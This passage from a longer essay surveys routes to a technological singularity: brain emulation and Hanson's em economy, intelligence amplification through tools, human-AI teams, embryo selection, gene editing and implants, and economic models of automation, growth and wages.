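As Chalmers noted, a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The gain would come from copying the emulated brain, running it faster and altering it, as people can with other software.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computers to run 100,000 emulations at human speed. It could run 1,000 copies of each researcher, or one copy of each at 1,000 times human speed. Either way, it gets 100,000 years of research labour per calendar year. But the copies would duplicate some of one another's work, so with λ at 0.6 they would make progress only 63 times as fast as the original team. The fast team would avoid this extra duplication because it is no larger than the original team, so it could do ten years of that team's work in less than four days.

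As with partly automated research, however, steps that nobody can hurry limit the gain. If experiments took a tenth of the fast team's time before the speedup, the team now makes progress only about ten times as fast. The slower copies could run many experiments side by side, given enough equipment. Speed is therefore more useful in mathematics, while biology may benefit more from extra copies. Emulated programmers who made the emulation software twice as efficient would also double their own workforce on the same machines, as in the software loop for AI.

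Memory is another reason to run an emulation faster rather than run more copies, because each copy needs its own memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, needs around 10^14 calculations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip calculates fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same rates per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would fill the memory of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 such chips but need the processing power of only about 1,200. The spare processing power could run the emulation several times faster than real time if the chips could exchange signals quickly enough. Communication between chips is the other main hardware problem.

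Experiments could raise the quality of thought as well as its speed. Researchers could alter a copy of an emulated mind, test it and restore the original if the change did harm, without knowing why a change might work. If one alteration in a thousand helped a person learn 1% faster, and the gains multiplied, seventy successes would double her learning speed. However, if emulations are conscious, these would be experiments on people, and governments might forbid them.

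### Mapping brains

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. The first, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. The FlyWire Consortium finished the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024 (Preserving Hope, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*). In *A connectomics milestone*, Google's Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the male fly connectome of September 2026 the largest brain map so far. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

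| Map | Neurons | Synaptic connections |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | About 300 | About 5,000 |
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | Over 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | Over 166,000 | 125 million |

The mouse map covers about 0.2% of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Proofreading has been the most expensive part of the work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI tools make so many fewer errors that proofreading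 a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, proofreading costs would drop from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions.

### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

Even a perfect connectome would not be an emulation. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells.

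Researchers used light to activate a worm's neurons and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often travelled differently than the wiring predicted because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

To fill such gaps, modellers need recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempt covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, but methods that cover so many cells are usually too slow to detect individual spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released preliminary data on the activity and wiring of a single larval zebrafish. Recording every neuron in a human brain may never be practical, so a human emulation will probably depend on learning from small animals how to infer a cell's behaviour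 from its structure and chemistry.

Some behaviour follows from wiring alone. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. They gave every neuron the same settings and calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. The model still predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches, and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming.

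In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. Its video showed a fly walking, grooming and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, but only a few neurons send commands, such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the model leaves out most learning.

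Preserving Hope points out that a short list of rules, such as "if dust, groom", could have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The video therefore provides hardly any evidence that the brain model works. Shiu's predictions about real neurons are much better evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth had privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another of the company's advisers, reposted Hayworth's comment.

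After the male fly connectome came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code and found that most of the demos he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demo said it had learned one song and could not play others. The new map could still lead to better models because it includes the nerve cord, which carries the signals that control the fly's legs.

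Forecasts for brain emulation differ greatly by species. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That timeline looks very unlikely, because current mapping projects aim to cover only 2–3% of a mouse brain. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

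### Hanson's emulation economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumed that human emulations, or "ems", would arrive within about a century, before other kinds of human-level AI. He then used standard economics and social science to work out what would follow.

Scanning would destroy the original brain, so volunteers would have to accept death or believe that they would live on as the copy. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expected at most about a thousand originals, chosen mostly from the most productive people alive. Each would give rise to a clan of perhaps billions of copies. Employers would often copy whole teams at once, and most copies would be deleted after a short task.

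Copying would also push wages down. If an emulated accountant earns $50 an hour and her hardware costs $2 an hour, whoever controls her file can profit by running more copies. Competition among the copies then lowers the wage until it is close to $2. Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about human population growth in 1798. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib, thought Malthus's model had failed for biological humans but would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

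The gap between wages and the cost of hardware matters a great deal to ems. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%. In its example, an em would earn either $3.00 or $2.02 an hour, so she could spend a third of her income as she liked or almost none of it. Clans could keep wages higher by agreeing not to undercut one another, although each would gain by breaking the agreement.

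In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined ems (emulated human minds) running at up to a thousand times human speed while biological humans retired on their investments. He expected the em economy to double every month or so, which roughly matched his extrapolation from past growth modes. After two years of monthly doubling, it would be almost 17 million times its original size.

### Doubts about the forecast

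Caplan doubted both the growth and the peace. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he wrote that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks would prevent the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. That is a strong claim, but doubling every month would require each dollar of capital to produce more than $8 a year, about 25 times as much as in the US today.

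He also argued that fast minds would go through many generations in one human lifetime, each with some chance of conflict. If ems ran a thousand times as fast as people and each em generation had a 0.1% chance of going to war with humans, the chance of war over one human generation would be 63%. This calculation assumes that the risk depends on how much time the ems experience. Weapons and factories run on ordinary time, which would slow some kinds of conflict.

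In his review for Econlib (2016), Caplan also objects that Hanson often expects ems to behave as humans usually do, when employers might copy only the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life. A society of such people would differ from a normal one. This objection weakens Hanson's predictions about customs and daily life more than his economics, because docile workers would accept low wages even more readily.

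AI might also overtake emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that risk in 2008, and it looks greater now that AI systems write much of the code at AI companies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking while people develop superintelligence. Current estimates make it doubtful that emulations would arrive in time.

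Hanson's economic predictions could hold up better under this change than his social ones. AI workers are as easy to copy as ems, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses similar reasoning about workers who multiply faster than physical capital such as railways. But his predictions about how ems would live depend on ems having human minds, and other AI systems may not resemble human minds. Even a world of ems might not consist of ordinary human minds for long. Bayesian Investor suggests that small changes to an emulated bonobo might produce something more intelligent than any person.

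More capable AI could speed up emulation by tracing neurons and fitting models, but someone would still have to scan the brain. In the Wellcome Trust estimate, imaging one mouse brain takes 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain would produce at least 2,000 times as much image data, so imaging it at the same speed would take 20,000 microscopes about ten years.

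## Raising human intelligence

Vinge's other routes make people more capable through better tools, networks, implants or genes. In 1993 he thought intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Engineers could improve a working mind without first having to find out what minds are and rebuild one in a machine. He also thought amplification had already begun without most of its developers noticing, because every better way of finding or sharing information adds to what a person can do. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

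This argument wrongly assumed that AI developers would have to find out what minds are. Training let them produce capable models that they still don't fully understand. A working brain is also an awkward starting point because it has no spare copy and takes about twenty years to mature, whereas an engineer can test a change on a copy of an AI model and delete the copy if the change fails. Amplification may still make people much more capable. Whether it could lead to a singularity depends on the size of the gain and on how soon those people can use their new ability to produce the next gain.

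### Ashby's selection amplifier

The theory of amplification goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that the Romans may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the great increase in physical power came from engines. A modern workman directs a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. The number is rhetorical, since IQ scores only rank people against one another, but he was serious about the method.

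Ashby treated problem-solving as selection. Producing possible answers is easy, because any random process will eventually produce the right one among countless wrong ones, so a mathematician differs from a doodling child in what she rejects. His example was an equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possibilities, which takes 73 binary digits (bits) to write down. He calculated that if someone recorded the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as bits, the molecules in one cubic centimetre would produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

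A person can amplify selection by choosing something that will do most of the selecting. A man who decides which of two plumbers to ring makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then picks that plumber's number out of 50,000 others in the telephone directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener who chooses a sieve lets it separate the stones from the soil.

The plumber example works because somebody had already compiled and sorted the directory. Without such stored knowledge, a machine has to search, and at a billion tries a second it would need nearly 400,000 years to go through every string of 13 symbols. The machine also needs a quick test for success. Ashby built a device called the Homeostat, which switched among about 300,000 random settings of its circuits until four needles came to rest in the centre. He hoped that a similar machine could find a form of society with fewer than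 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. But the Homeostat could test a setting almost at once, whereas a trial on a real society would take years.

The amplifier creates a feedback loop only if its owner uses it to design a better amplifier. By then the machine would do nearly all the selecting, and the owner would be no more intelligent than before. Ashby's idea therefore leads at least as naturally to AI as to more capable people.

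### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person together with language, tools and working methods, rather than raise anyone's native intelligence. He adopted Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" after first rejecting it.

To show how much tools matter, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, their writing became larger when they hurried, and their hands tired. He argued that if people had never had a lighter pencil, they would have organised commerce and government differently, and fewer of them would have worked out long arguments on paper. He saw no reason why better systems should not improve thinking as much as technology had improved travel since the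 horse and the sailing boat. That would be a very large gain, since a jet airliner flies about seventy times as fast as a horse trots.

Engelbart's plan relied on a feedback loop. A group of four to six programmers would develop tools for the kind of programming their own research required. Each improvement would speed up work on the next, which Engelbart called the "regenerative" feature of the plan. He chose programmers partly because anyone can check whether a program works. He thought the group should add more careful measurement if a year or so passed without obvious gains.

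Engelbart's laboratory followed this plan, and in 1968 he demonstrated a computer system with a mouse, linked documents and shared screens that his staff used in their own work. Programmers have also improved their own tools, writing compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, and later building huge public libraries of reusable code. These tools made programmers far more productive, but they did not start an intelligence explosion. People still had to decide what to build next and find out why it failed, and that work remained a bottleneck.

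AI companies now run a stronger version of the loop, because their tools can also suggest what to build and find the faults. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress is the best evidence that such a loop can speed up research. However, each pass through the loop improves the AI model and leaves the programmers' brains unchanged.

### What people gain from working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people who use AI with people who don't. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the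 AI working alone, whichever was better.

Much depended on which of them was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One experiment that used the same design for several tasks illustrates the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
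| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In most of the 106 experiments, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. With the hotel reviews, people who overruled the AI made four more correct answers wrong per hundred than they corrected. With the birds, people knew enough to see when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice, but they did not test this directly.

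Those results are dated, because most of the experiments used older systems that classify or predict instead of models that write. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore had AI agents search the newer literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the small share of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Pairs did better when the person and the AI worked on different parts of a task, although that could reflect other features of the experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, since humans checked only 30 at each stage. The search also left out work awaiting peer review, so the models in these experiments were mostly weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

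Whether a team of a person and an AI counts as a success depends on the aim. A gain of half a standard deviation on many kinds of task is substantial if the aim is to make the person more capable, and it takes weeks instead of a generation. But if the aim is the best possible result, people help only while they know something the AI does not.

The advantage of pairing people with computers can shrink as computers improve, as it has in chess. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won such an event online against grandmasters who also had computers, largely because they were good at deciding which program to consult and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

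This weakens Vinge's hope, expressed in his 2005 talk, that amplification might let researchers keep up as a runaway approached. Researchers might have to accept worse or slower results to stay involved. That could still be worthwhile, because the experiments measured only performance, and a person who lowers a system's accuracy may also stop it from doing something harmful. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that people and AI systems form some judgements separately before comparing them, so that scientists do not simply repeat the machine's answer.

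### Groups and networks

Vinge also looked for superhuman ability in groups. He proposed software that would make a team more effective than its members, and he thought the Internet, which joined millions of people, was progressing faster than any other form of amplification. His friend Mike Gannis had argued that enhanced people would be dangerous because they would still have the aggression of an evolved species, while designers could leave aggression out of a machine. Vinge agreed that this was a danger but answered that as many people as possible should benefit from amplification, since humanity as a whole was already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

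A large organisation can do things that no individual can, such as design an airliner, but it is harder to establish that groups have anything like a general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues published *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence in the group. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one dominated the conversation.

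Other researchers questioned both parts of this result. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking did not help. Also in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the tasks were too weakly related to support one general factor.

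Woolley, Christoph Riedl and others replied in 2021 with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, which pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger sample makes the factor more credible, though two of the researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the original study. The size of individual IQ's effect is still in doubt.

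Even a well-established factor would fall short of what Vinge needed, because it would show that some groups are consistently better than others, not that a good group is more intelligent than its best member. The feedback is also limited. In an afternoon, a team can change how it runs meetings, then use the improved meetings to find further changes. But once everyone speaks in turn and listens, little remains to improve in that respect. Larger gains have come from inventions such as printing and the Internet, which took decades to spread. A group of a hundred also has 4,950 pairs of people who might need to talk, compared with 45 in a group of ten.

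### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection would change the brain itself. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score takes three steps to work out:

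1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains 5% of the variance, its own standard deviation across the population is √0.05 × 15, or 3.35 points.
2. Embryos from the same couple vary less than embryos from unrelated couples. They show about half the genetic variance, so the standard deviation among them is 3.35 × √0.5, or 2.37 points.
3. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 2.37 by 1.54 gives a gain of about 3.6 IQ points.

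The real gain is smaller, because part of a score's accuracy comes from differences between families. Highly educated parents give their children both their genes and a home full of books, so a variant can predict a child's IQ without affecting it. That part of the score is useless for choosing between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. If the score were 30% less effective among siblings, the gain would fall to about 2.6 points.

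Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, reached a similar figure of about 2.5 points, with a wide range of possible outcomes for any one child. They also found that the gain rises very slowly with the number of embryos and faster with the accuracy of the score. The formula shows the same thing:

| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 5% of variance | Gain if it explains 20% |
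|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 15.4 points |

An average gain of 3.6 points makes little difference to a single family, because the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 60% of the time. Karavani's team tested the method on real families using height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was actually the tallest in 7 of 28 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the family average. If each family had ten children, picking one at random would have found the tallest in about three of the 28 families.

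Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had been more hopeful five years earlier, calculating in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 11.5 IQ points. They used the same formula as Karavani's team but assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which requires a score that explains about half of all variance in IQ. They were estimating what selection might achieve with mature genetics, while Karavani's team estimated what it could do in 2019.

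So far the evidence is closer to the lower estimate. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the upper limit on the gain from choosing among ten embryos at 6 IQ points, even with the best possible score from the usual type of genetic study. By the formula above, such a score would explain about 14% of the variance. Those studies mostly cover common variants, so better data on rare ones might raise the limit. Shai Carmi, who worked with Karavani, told Progress Educational Trust that larger gains might be possible in about twenty years, particularly for IQ.

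A small average gain in IQ would matter if everyone had it. Raising every child's IQ by 3.6 points would slightly more than double the share of people above 145, from about 1.4 in a thousand to 2.9, and a gain of 11.5 points would raise it more than ninefold. But if one child in fifty came from a selected embryo and gained 3.6 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 2%. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) notes that this screening is not part of standard fertility treatment and that professional societies have warned against using it yet, although companies already sell it in some countries.

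Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, probably in part because of better schooling and health. A single round of embryo selection would add about as much as one decade of that rise, and the whole rise did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

Embryo selection could feed back on itself, since more intelligent people might improve the genetics behind it, but they would first have to grow up and train as scientists, which takes at least 25 years. If both parents in every generation came from selected embryos and each round added 3.6 IQ points, five rounds would add at most 18 points in about 125 years. Even if each new AI model took a year to develop, 25 would arrive before the first selected children began their research.

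Shulman and Bostrom described a way to select embryos over several generations without waiting for children to grow up. Scientists have turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, and those stem cells into working eggs. If this worked in humans, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos instead of ten. A laboratory could also make eggs and sperm from the best embryos, combine them, select again and repeat. If each round took a year, five generations of selection would take five years.

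The gains from repeated genetic selection might not simply add together. Researchers estimate the effects of variants from the genomes of ordinary people, and a few rounds of strong selection would produce combinations that hardly anyone has ever had. Nobody could check the predictions until the children were old enough to be tested. Repeated selection could therefore bring a large jump in one generation, but the next improvement in the method would have to come from those children once they grew up, or from scientists who were not enhanced.

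### Editing genes

Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. Suppose a helpful variant is carried by half of all copies of a certain gene and explains 0.01% of the variance in IQ. Each copy of the variant then adds about 0.2 IQ points. Changing one copy of each of fifty such genes would add about 11 points if the effects simply added up.

Genetic studies usually link a stretch of DNA to higher scores without showing which variant in it is responsible, so many of the fifty edits would do nothing. The risk of harm also grows with the number of edits. If each had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one of fifty would is 39%. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in a single gene to resist HIV, and even that change differed from cell to cell. Edited children would take as long to grow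 up as selected ones, so editing might increase the gain per generation but would not speed up the loop.

### Implants

Direct links between brains and computers would avoid the wait for a new generation. In 1993 Vinge thought such links were feasible at low data rates and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. He doubted that surgeons could simply add a fast connection to an adult brain and suggested it might have to be in place while the brain developed.

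Implants have since restored abilities at far lower rates. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, reported in 2024 that its first patient, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, had moved a computer cursor by thought at about 8 bits per second. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford described a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of the disease ALS. An implant let her produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, though about a quarter of the words were wrong. At roughly five bits per word, a common estimate for English, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits per second. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues in California reached 97.5% accuracy with another patient.

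These results have transformed the lives of a few patients, but they have not given anyone abilities beyond those of healthy people. A faster connection might not do so either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but think and act at only about 10, a rate that a skilled typist already roughly matches. If their estimate is right, the main limit is inside the brain, and a faster connection to a computer would mostly carry information that the person could not use.

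An implant that improved thinking itself would avoid this problem. The closest attempt so far was to improve memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patients' brain activity when the patients remembered something correctly, then stimulated the same region with similar patterns. Scores on memory tests rose by about a third. The few patients in the study all had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so nobody knows whether the method would help a healthy person.

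Using brain implants to design better ones would be slow because every new device needs animal tests, surgery and clinical trials. An engineer with an implant would also still work at the same 10 bits per second as her colleagues, unless the implant improved more than her typing. Neuralink took almost eight years from its founding in 2016 to its first human implant in January 2024. In that time, language models went from barely writing a coherent paragraph to passing the American bar exam.

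## Human work, wages and economic growth

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would recognize an approaching singularity by its effects on the job market, as automation replaced increasingly high-level jobs. Software for algebra and engineering design had already taken over much routine work, so he thought truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He expected the old prediction of mass technological unemployment to finally come true near the singularity.

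Productive work can become concentrated among fewer people without causing unemployment, as it did in farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900. Fewer than 2% do today, and they feed a much larger population. Other workers found jobs that machines could not do. Vinge's forecast would therefore hold only if machines left no such jobs, or took them over faster than people could move into them.

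### When machines can do any job

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) divides history by which input is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and wages stayed at subsistence, as in Kremer's model. Since then, people have been able to build machines much faster than they can raise workers, so labour has become scarce. Wages in advanced countries have risen about twentyfold along with output.

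Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do any task a person can, would end the scarcity of labour. Korinek writes output as Y = A × F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour and M is machines that can replace it. Because M is added to L, companies can expand their workforce by building more machines.

If machines can do human work, investment alone can raise output much further. Suppose capital accounts for a third of output in the standard production formula. Doubling capital with the same workforce then raises output by only 26%. If companies can double the machine workforce too, and machines far outnumber people, output almost doubles, and so do the resources for building more machines. The whole economy can then grow as a self-reproducing industry would, and faster still as the machines improve.

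Even partial automation can raise growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model by Joseph Zeira in which technology improves at a rate g and machines do a share a of all tasks. Output per person then grows at g/(1 − a) in the long run. If g is 1%, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine-tenths.

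Natural resources might hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which land and other resources account for 5% of output and machines can do everything else. In that economy, each 1% of technical progress would produce 20% growth. They add that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface over the same period, so a hard limit is probably far off.

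Economists disagree about whether automated research would make growth singular. In Korinek and Suh's model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), growth becomes singular once machines do enough of the work in both research and production, but in Restrepo's model, from *We Won't be Missed* (2025), it does not. The models differ mainly in what determines the supply of machines. Korinek and Suh let a growing economy buy ever more capital, which speeds up research further, while Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. In his model, output grows at 1 + 1/β times the rate of compute, where β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 3, roughly the value for the US economy as a whole, 30% growth in compute leads to 40% growth in output, which is extraordinarily fast but only exponential.

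### One slow task

All these results change if some necessary task stays slow. Suppose 100 workers build houses, and each house needs one set of plans and one round of construction. A worker can do either job once a year, so 50 people draw plans, 50 build, and they finish 50 houses a year. If AI makes planning a thousand times as fast, one person can draw all the plans in about a tenth of her time and spend the rest building with everyone else. Output then rises to 99.9 houses, slightly less than double, even though planning takes almost no labor. If the planners could not learn to build, output would stay at 50 houses.

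Planning falls from half the cost of a house to about 0.1%, so making it even cheaper would barely reduce the total. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Sectors where productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while services where it rises slowly become a larger part and hold back overall growth. Charles Jones illustrates the limit with computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as a person had in the 1970s, but does not make that user 100 million times as productive.

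Aghion and colleagues use such weak links to explain why two centuries of automation have not kept raising the growth rate. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 1% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output per person grows at about 2% a year, close to the US average for the past 150 years. People would still do 37% of the original tasks after a century and 5% after three centuries. Yet in one of the paper's examples, labour still earns about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because the tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Past growth could therefore have been steady despite continual automation, but this does not show that growth would stay steady if automation sped up.

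Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if Baumol's effect keeps total growth low. Slow growth can hide such gains partly because GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. A product that accounts for 1% of spending adds only 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth even if its output grows by 10%. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, concludes that theory alone gives little indication of what full automation would do to GDP growth.

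The slowest tasks may not stay slow, because their rising cost gives companies a reason to automate them. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do a job at some price, however high, growing wages will eventually make it worth buying. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year and the price of a machine that could do it stays at $1 million a year. The machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 151 years if wages grow 2% a year, or about 31 years if they grow 10%. Slow tasks can therefore delay full automation for a long time, but they prevent it only if machines can never do some essential task, or if people refuse to let them.

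### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As compute grows, machines can take over harder tasks. This raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, where each worker's labor is worth less.

Their equations show how these effects combine. The table assumes that the economy has enough machines to do ten times as much work as its people, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

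| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

As automation spreads, wages more than quadruple at first, then lose nearly all of that gain. Once machines can do more than about 91% of tasks, there are too few machines to do them all, so some people work alongside them and earn exactly what a machine would earn for the same work. The same logic pushes the wages of Hanson's emulations down to the cost of their hardware, a floor unrelated to what a person needs to live on.

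The number of machines is fixed in the table, but a real economy would build more. Each additional machine makes human labour scarcer again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's main settings, wages can rise for ever if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain. Faster automation speeds up wage growth until the rate reaches 9% a year, then slows it between 9% and 18%. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages fall to the floor.

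They simulated four futures:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at about 2%.
- **AGI in twenty years:** wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth reaches 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years:** wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation:** machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

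In these simulations, wages fall no lower than a little over a third of their starting level. This floor would be higher if automated research also raised the productivity of people and machines. Wages do worse if production depends on a natural resource in fixed supply. If such a resource accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

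In a version of the model where some people's skills are harder to automate than others', wages keep rising for a shrinking group of superstars while most workers lose out. Vinge predicted something similar.

Customers might prefer people for some work even if machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep labour scarce and wages growing. Trammell and Korinek compare such work to horses and sailing boats, on which people still spend a good deal even though engines replaced them long ago. The comparison is only partly comforting, because the number of working horses has fallen enormously.

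### Why wages might not collapse

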